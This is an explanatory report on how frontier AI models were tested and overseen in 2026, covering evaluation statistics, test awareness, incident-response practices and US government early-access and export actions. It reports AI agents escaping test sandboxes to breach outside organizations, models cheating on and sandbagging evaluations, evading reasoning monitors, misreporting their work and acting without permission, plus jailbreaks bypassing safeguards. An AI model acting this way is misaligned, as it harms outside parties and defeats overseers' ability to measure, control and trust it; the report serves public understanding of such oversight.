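OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. When it released Astra, OpenAI said the model stayed within its authorized scope better than Sol did. The company had simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehavior, or about one in every 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73.

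The two findings are compatible because OpenAI measured how often the model misbehaved in the company's everyday coding work, while the British institute looked for one kind of attack in a simulation. Astra could behave better than Sol in everyday work and still be more prone to that attack. OpenAI's figures offer some reassurance to a customer who uses Astra to fix billing software, but someone who maintains widely used free software has more reason to worry about the British result.

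OpenAI began the rollout on September 3, and the British institute published its result on September 28. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew of the finding before launch. The company restricted Astra's hacking abilities in the ordinary product, but there is no public evidence that the British test prompted the restriction or delayed the release.

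## What a test before release can and cannot show

Every test covers only a sample of situations, and the testers choose the sample, as the conflicting findings on GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that nobody can test a model in every environment it might meet, so developers have to rely on stand-ins.

### Days instead of months

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week that spring to meet a launch date. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, when they had previously had months. A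 person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

Both accounts rely largely on unnamed people, and neither identifies a danger that a longer test would have caught. OpenAI also makes the fair reply that automated tests do in hours what people used to do in weeks. According to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time (measured in A100s, an older Nvidia chip) on automated searches for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. A thousand of these chips would take about a month to do that work.

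But more computers speed up only the tests that somebody has already designed. The British institute spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Judging what a test finds also takes time. The American experts who examined ChatGPT Agent in 2025 at first dismissed the flaws that later gave them a working attack, and a tester with only a few days might have stopped before finding it.

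### What a clean result rules out

A short test usually means few trials, and a few trials say surprisingly little about rare failures. Suppose a model passes 300 safety trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all 300 is:

(1 − *p*)^300

If a model fails in 1% of uses, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure. A tester who sees 300 such passes can say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails no more than about once in 100 uses. If people then use it a million times, a failure rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 failures. Statisticians call the general shortcut the "rule of three": after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to one failure in 100,000 uses, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

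Small samples leave just as much uncertainty about what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts, a result that fits any true success rate from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which fits almost the same range, so nobody can tell from these figures which model was better at the attack.

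| Result | Observed rate | True rates that fit it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 trials | 0% | up to 1% |
| 2 successes in 10 attempts | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 successes in 10 attempts | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 12 successes in 12 attempts | 100% | 74% to 100% |

The last row shows GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Zero Energy in December 2026. The institute had predicted that no model released that year would break into the network. For a release decision, the exact success rate often matters less than whether the model can do the task at all. One success proves that it can, but a model that fails every attempt, however many there are, may still be capable of it.

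Some failures are so rare that an ordinary test will almost certainly miss them. One developer disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including an incident. Tests can also miss more common failures. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat real coding tasks from its own employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A model with that failure rate would complete a 300-trial test without a failure almost half the time.

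A score of 0% therefore means little without the number of trials. No failures in 50 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. At GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that Sol had done so in 48% of cases when it ran without the public product's safeguards, and Astra in 0%. Six days later, the company expanded the limitations section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The British result on supply-chain attacks, published later that month, confirmed this.

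All these calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent trials. An attacker searches for the one wording in ten thousand that works and then uses it every time, instead of sending requests at random.

### Testers who get too little out of a model

A poor score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not bring out its full ability, a task researchers call "elicitation". Because elicitation can always fall short, the British institute treats its results as minimums. After testing GPT-6.2 Astra, it said that actual abilities probably exceeded those it had reported.

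Testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some declines. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back, but the evaluators may simply have measured different skills. Either way, a decision based only on OpenAI's own tests would have relied on one of the lower estimates of the model's progress.

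Safeguard tests that are too simple have a similar weakness. Many send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that such tests may not show how a model behaves in a real conversation, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a request at first and grant it 15 messages later, after the user has gradually changed the context.

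A test can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it, if the model finds a way to score without doing the task. The British institute counted how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models broke the rules of its hacking tests, for example by searching online for the answer or attacking systems outside the task. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Nobody had prompted the models to do this. The institute calls the behavior cheating but does not claim that it shows an intent to deceive, and it warns that its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

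METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it made the model almost impossible to measure. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had tested, and its result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

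| How METR scored rule-breaking attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |
| Left out | too uncertain to use |

Each way of scoring these attempts has a flaw. A model that took a shortcut might have managed the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempt out discards some of the most informative tasks. The highest figure, nearly seven working weeks, is also far longer than the longest task in the set, so it is mostly extrapolation. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

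The choice of scoring rule could change a release decision. Under the first rule, Sol was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on the market, which would be an argument for releasing it. Under the second, it was far more capable than any model METR had measured. A law that set a limit on this score would also have to specify how to count cheating.

### Models that recognize a test

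Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized many of its safety tests and generally behaved unusually well once it had. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model told the tester it suspected a test or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Because a model can recognize a test without saying so, Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found patterns that tracked fake or suspicious content. When they partly suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

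The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing tests explained only part of its good results. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. But it could not rule out that this had lowered the rate of deception in its tests.

An OpenAI study found that models behaved less safely in a test than in real use, the opposite of what we would expect if recognizing a test made models look safer than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task, and compared the results with similar moments in anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI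 admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

Success depended on what purpose the model inferred for the test. When models correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they mistook it for a test of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in text the model reads, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they ignored the genuine warning as part of an attack. Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it.

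The study covers only six models from one company, and the match between test cases and real cases is approximate. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help rank them. But a ranking does not show whether the best model is good enough. If recognition sometimes makes a model look better and sometimes worse, testers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

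The worst case is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call "sandbagging". In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that a person could instruct a model to do this on tests of dangerous abilities, or the model could do it on its own, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers can currently tell. Sandbagging would defeat a capability evaluation altogether, because the model's low score would look the same as one caused by a real lack of ability.

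Developers can make tests more realistic, as Anthropic does by building scenarios from real internal work. OpenAI also has a new model continue anonymized conversations while a second model imitates the responses of the tools, but an inconsistency in those responses can reveal that it is a test. Developers can also use AI "auditors", which use a lot of computing time to adjust a situation until the model misbehaves. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. These methods help, but OpenAI says that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In its November 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, where researchers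 most often find signs that a model has recognized a test.

### The model people use later

A test shows how a model behaves on the day of the test, with the tools and safeguards it has then. The model, tools and safeguards can all change later. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, speakers from Japan's AI Safety Institute argued that an AI system's behavior also depends on the users, data and other software it interacts with in operation, so testers cannot fully determine that behavior beforehand.

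The simplest way for a model to gain abilities after testing is for someone to connect it to new tools. A model that can only write text might draft a convincing fraudulent email. If a customer connects the same model to a mail server and a list of addresses, it can send ten thousand, although its weights have not changed. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it acknowledged that test scores cannot account for every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave this as one reason for releasing the model in stages.

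Further training changes the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been on sale for almost a year, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later said the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. A few expert testers had thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Customers can also retrain models if the developer allows it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that they could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents.

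Safeguards can also weaken as attackers find and share new jailbreaks. Anthropic has warned that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against them, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Newer models can also be easier to jailbreak. Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse.

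It makes sense to test a model again after every important change and to monitor how people use it. Methods for monitoring are still immature. The testing center held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, and NIST (2026) listed the gaps and open questions, along with repeated calls for more guidance. Neither retesting nor monitoring helps much once a model's weights have been published.

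### Harm during the tests themselves

A check before release can miss harm that a model causes during development. In 2026, agents from several companies reached outside systems while their developers were still training or testing them. Testing can be riskier than ordinary use because evaluators often remove a model's safeguards, give it powerful tools and set it a task that rewards breaking into something. In those tests, the isolation of the test environment is the only protection for everyone else.

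The best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face in July. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents were working on a cybersecurity test that should have been cut off from the internet. They got online and broke into the platform to look for solutions to problems they could not solve. OpenAI's researchers traced the behavior to training that had rewarded it. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

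At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company mainly blamed operational failures. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the test machines had a live internet connection, while the instructions told the models they were in an offline simulation. Mistaking a real situation for a test may be more dangerous than recognizing a test, because a model that would leave a real company alone can do real damage if it believes the company is part of an exercise. Hsu and Arnesen found the same kind of confusion on a smaller scale. In 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use, OpenAI's models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

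OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 such incidents between July and October, and about half of them affected an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company. By his own count, the true number is over 80, but his company sells help with incidents like these, so that figure needs some caution. He also reports that OpenAI told Australia about its agents' breach of a government health portal 84 days after it happened, and that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days.

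OpenAI was much faster in September. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's new monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which they used tools.

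Testing can also put the testers' own systems at risk. In the British institute's study of cheating, one task had a setup error that made it impossible to solve. One model responded by trying to get into the institute's testing infrastructure from outside. The attempt set off a security alert, and the institute said it might have worked against weaker defenses.

Many of the known incidents involved models that OpenAI never planned to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report. To be useful, a check on these models has to happen before training or testing begins and cover the test environment as well as the model.

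### The ten practices of October 2026

The federal government responded on October 16, 2026, when the testing center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA emphasized unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

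The practices are about a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. An ordinary cybersecurity incident has a computer system as its target, whereas here the AI system is the source. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The National Law Review sets out the practices in five stages:

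| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare (1–2) | Give agents only the access they need, assume they will find gaps in the controls, and start work only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect (3–4) | Watch the model, its software and the network, and test the monitors as an attacker would |
| Respond (5–6) | Keep the evidence, shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones |
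| Recover (7) | Restart only after checking that the repaired controls would have caught the incident |
| Report (8–10) | Tell the victims, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Much of this advice applies directly to the summer's failures. Under the first practice, an operator lets agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. Following it should have exposed the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's breaches before any test began. Automatic shutdown, another of the practices, would have removed the delay between the alert and the stop in September. In their advice on recovery, the agencies warn against repairs that make future misbehavior harder to detect. If a developer simply trains a model not to repeat the behavior that set off an alarm, the model may learn to avoid the alarm instead.

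The definition leaves out some important cases. If a hidden instruction on a web page tricks an agent into stealing data, the agencies count the theft as instructed, so it is not a control incident. But investigators may not know in the first hours whether an attacker was involved. The TechRadar article also objects that the guidance is for developers, whereas the victims of the summer's breaches were mostly organizations that were not testing any AI. The agencies advise developers to notify victims, including those whose systems were only used to reach the final target, but they cannot require it unless some other law does.

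The practices supply a useful part of the first element of an enforceable standard and little of the other two. They describe good conduct in some detail, but qualify much of it with phrases such as "where possible". They encourage developers to bring in independent auditors and to share incidents with the testing center and the NSA, but no official checks whether they do. Ignoring all ten practices breaks no rule, though the National Law Review expects courts and insurers to start using them to judge whether a developer acted reasonably. NIST plans further guidance on agents and AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, but that would also be voluntary.

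### What OpenAI did with its own bad results

Despite these weaknesses, tests changed what OpenAI sold in the autumn of 2026. In June the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its internal rules, after Sol found flaws in two web browsers but did not build a complete attack on its own. Astra did build one on its own, and OpenAI rated it Critical, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company then kept the model's full hacking abilities from ordinary customers. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also isolated the model more strictly inside the company, monitored everything it did, and added an alignment test that future models would have to pass before staff could use them.

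That is close to what pre-release testing should achieve. Before the public got the model, a stated test result led to a stated restriction on the ability that the test had found.

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. She described a trade-off with "laziness", since a model that stops to ask at every obstacle gets less done. The decision was probably expensive, because OpenAI announced it one day before its conference for software developers, where it had launched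 new models in the past.

People outside OpenAI could partly verify its decision about Astra. The British institute tested a version without the public product's protections and could confirm that it was very good at hacking, and customers can see that the ordinary product refuses many requests. For GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders have little to go on besides OpenAI's account. No independent tester is known to have examined the model, and the public cannot try it. Jain said it did not quite meet the company's bar, but she did not say what score would have met it.

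The release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes it harder to tell where that bar is. OpenAI released the model in November, after finding that it matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This seems to be a milder form of the dishonesty that had helped lead OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The difference in degree may well justify the different decision, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI has argued that decisions about AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. Its chief scientist was among 22 experts who called in September for auditors inside frontier companies and "concrete safety requirements", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to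 Safety Worries* (2026).

An outside tester also could not have forced either decision. If OpenAI had seen the same results and launched GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule, it would not have broken any known term of its agreement with the testing center. The company remains free to reverse both decisions. Officials could have asked OpenAI to hold the model back. A government request was enough in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported.

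## The June 2026 order and the releases the government held up

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on how the government should get early access to powerful AI models. The order let developers choose whether to take part, and officials had not yet written the procedure. By the end of the month, officials had nonetheless forced Anthropic to shut off two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 rather than offer it to the public.

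### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a secret test of hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for showing models to the government.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly build the test, and the NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting CISA, Pentagon officials and the White House's advisers on cybersecurity and science. Read strictly, the order doesn't specify who applies the threshold to a particular model, but it is usually read as giving the director that job too.

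Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that this could be a move away from the compute thresholds the government used before. The main weakness of those thresholds is that they miss capable models trained with little compute. A test of ability avoids this problem but is harder to plan around, because a developer cannot know how its model will score on a secret test until the model exists and the government has tested it. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a beginner through growing a virus would not qualify unless it was also good at cyberattacks.

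Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- choose, together with the government, which partners get the model early

Early access is supposed to let defenders, such as banks and power companies, use the model to find and fix security flaws in their own software before attackers get an equally capable tool.

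The 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no period between partner access and public release, so the government gets no extra time and the developer has no guaranteed launch date. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers its model for a week still counts as taking part.

The order does not specify which agency examines the model during those days or what should happen if the result is alarming. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what would happen if the government had not finished when the time ran out, or if it disagreed with the developer about a fix. The developer could apparently release the model anyway. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies are ready for the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials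 under Trump, and the order provided no new money.

The last part of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what section 3 authorizes. Agencies can still use powers they already have under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of these powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

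### The draft that Trump withdrew

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but called off the ceremony. The text of that draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was voluntary like the final order and had an identical clause against licensing, although The Next Web described the draft as proposing a mandatory 90-day review. The important difference was that the draft gave the government access for up to 90 days instead of 30.

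Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. According to Gizmodo's summary of press reports, the venture capitalist David Sacks had warned him the night before that a review could slow American companies and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. The Brennan Center reports that Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. Other Trump allies, including Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives, had urged him to sign and wanted more government oversight of dangerous models.

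The lost 60 days could matter for difficult tests, since some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities reportedly emerged only after two months. But neither version required developers to give the government any time.

### The two orders compared

| | 2023 order (14110), section 4.2 | 2026 order (14409), section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computation used in training, above a published threshold | Skill at cyberattack and defense, above a classified threshold |
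| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, escape from human control | Cyberattacks |
| Tester | The developer | The government, which also writes the benchmark |
| Duty | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None; a developer may offer access |
| Consequence | None for a bad result; a fine or prison for willfully withholding the report | None, either for a bad result or for staying out |
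| Publication | Thresholds public, company reports confidential | Benchmark and threshold classified, framework unpublished |

The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, while section 3 of the 2026 order cites no particular statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift between the two orders, from making models behave in line with human values toward protecting computer systems and the models themselves from attack.

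The 2026 order is weaker on paper because a developer may ignore it. But if a developer complies, federal experts can examine the model itself and learn things the developer did not look for or chose not to report.

### A framework the public cannot read

The administration met its August deadline. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House briefed a few companies, reportedly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and told them it would not publish the document. The order does not require this secrecy, since it classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes.

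Much of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites. They said the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would go beyond the order's cyber benchmark, but it is unclear how the two definitions relate.

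During the 30-day review, the framework limits which employees can use the model and requires it to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. These precautions make sense because the Congressional Research Service had warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, which may bring in more expertise but also makes it harder to know who is responsible for the decision.

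Officials encouraged the companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This helps with one weakness of earlier testing, because reviewers are more likely to see the version that customers will get. But it also means they see it when the developer has the least time to fix problems and the strongest commercial reasons to release it.

The framework leaves out open models, whose release nobody can undo, and specifies that it does not restrict them once they are public. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Even then, it would do little about Chinese models, because a voluntary procedure depends on developers wanting a good relationship with Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that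 it was "never going to be the right tool" for them. Others told Axios that exempting open models could help Chinese developers, who make many of the best ones.

The companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In a September letter shared with Semafor, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

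The nonprofit Protect Democracy tried to obtain it through the Freedom of Information Act. It filed a request on August 7 and sued on September 1, as Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) recounts. The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents. On October 30 the government refused to release any of them, though it had to supply an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the 30 records, which come to 60 pages:

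| Record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | May 24 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 |

Even unread, the 28 messages are the most informative because they show that the government was clearing early users five weeks before it finished the framework and was still doing so in September. The government argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials decide which of them may use the model.

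Protect Democracy had also asked which law the framework rests on. The government offered only one record on that point, the May 24 draft, written three days after the canceled signing. A fuller legal analysis may exist elsewhere, but the search did not produce one.

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. Someone therefore seems to have classified at least part of the document, though the order left it unclassified and officials had described it to company staff. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

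### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a flaw found after launch

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public. Mythos goes to selected users who need the model's full abilities, such as finding and exploiting security holes.

On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. A developer usually does not know its users' nationality and so cannot block only foreign nationals.

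The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive under its power over exports of sensitive technology. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains how the directive could cover a foreign employee in San Francisco. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government has not published the directive, so outsiders cannot check which provision it used. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

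The letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN later identified Amazon as the source of the warning, saying it had reported a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

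That reply is only partly convincing. If Fable without its safeguards was much better at hacking than anything else on the market, even a common weakness was a good reason for concern. But if other public models could find the same security holes, shutting down Fable protected very little. The government would have needed to compare the models to know which was true, and it has not published a comparison.

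Testing before release therefore seems to have contributed little. The testing center had apparently examined Anthropic's model a few days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the examination hardly influenced the decision. The NSA's benchmark could not have played a part, because officials had only just begun their 60-day period for developing it. A report from another company about a product already in use prompted the shutdown. Earlier evaluations mattered indirectly, since nobody would have worried about unlocking Mythos-level abilities without knowing that Mythos was dangerous.

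The Commerce Department lifted the restriction in two steps. In late June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to selected American organizations that the government trusted. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

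He did not say what the model had to achieve to win that approval. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had added a safeguard against the bypass and had fixed the weaknesses that officials raised, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic also promised to:

- do more to find and fix security risks in its models
- work with the government on security for Mythos, Fable and future releases
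- report malicious activity involving its models

In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to require a license again if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. These promises are therefore backed by a legal threat, unlike the 2023 commitments and the testing agreements. But the public has no precise standard for judging whether Anthropic is keeping its promises.

Some critics suspected that the export controls had another motive, the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge had found that action unconstitutional. The Brennan Center notes that allies of the administration denied any connection between the dispute and the export controls. The denial would have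 been easier to believe if the government had publicly explained its evidence.

### GPT-5.6: a delay by request

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. At the government's request, it instead began with what it called "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". Before the launch, the company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and had told them which partners would take part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it.

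No law is known to have required the delay. OpenAI was complying with a request, although it had just seen the government shut off a competitor's models. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access.

Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release.

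Testing's contribution is much harder to identify here than in Anthropic's case. CNN attributed the request to the model's advanced capabilities, but no one has publicly named a specific flaw. OpenAI had not rated the model at its highest level of cyber risk in its own tests. Federal testers may have had their own findings, but neither the request nor the approval came with published results.

It is also unclear what changed between June 26 and July 8. Officials may have used the time to finish their tests, or to give defenders a head start on patching their software. Either would be a sensible reason for a two-week delay. Officials may also have become more comfortable with the model without anything about it changing.

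The delay also departed from the order's design. Section 3 offers the government access before trusted partners get a model, but OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 while the general public waited. The order sets no time limit for a delay between partner access and public release. The first of the government's 28 withheld messages is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview. It may concern either GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5, which went to selected organizations at about the same time.

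Early access did not always lead to a known delay. On July 21 Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, though not in name. He writes that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when it may be released to the public. No single step created this power, but the export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what could happen to them, and OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks later. On this view, agreeing under such a threat is not really voluntary.

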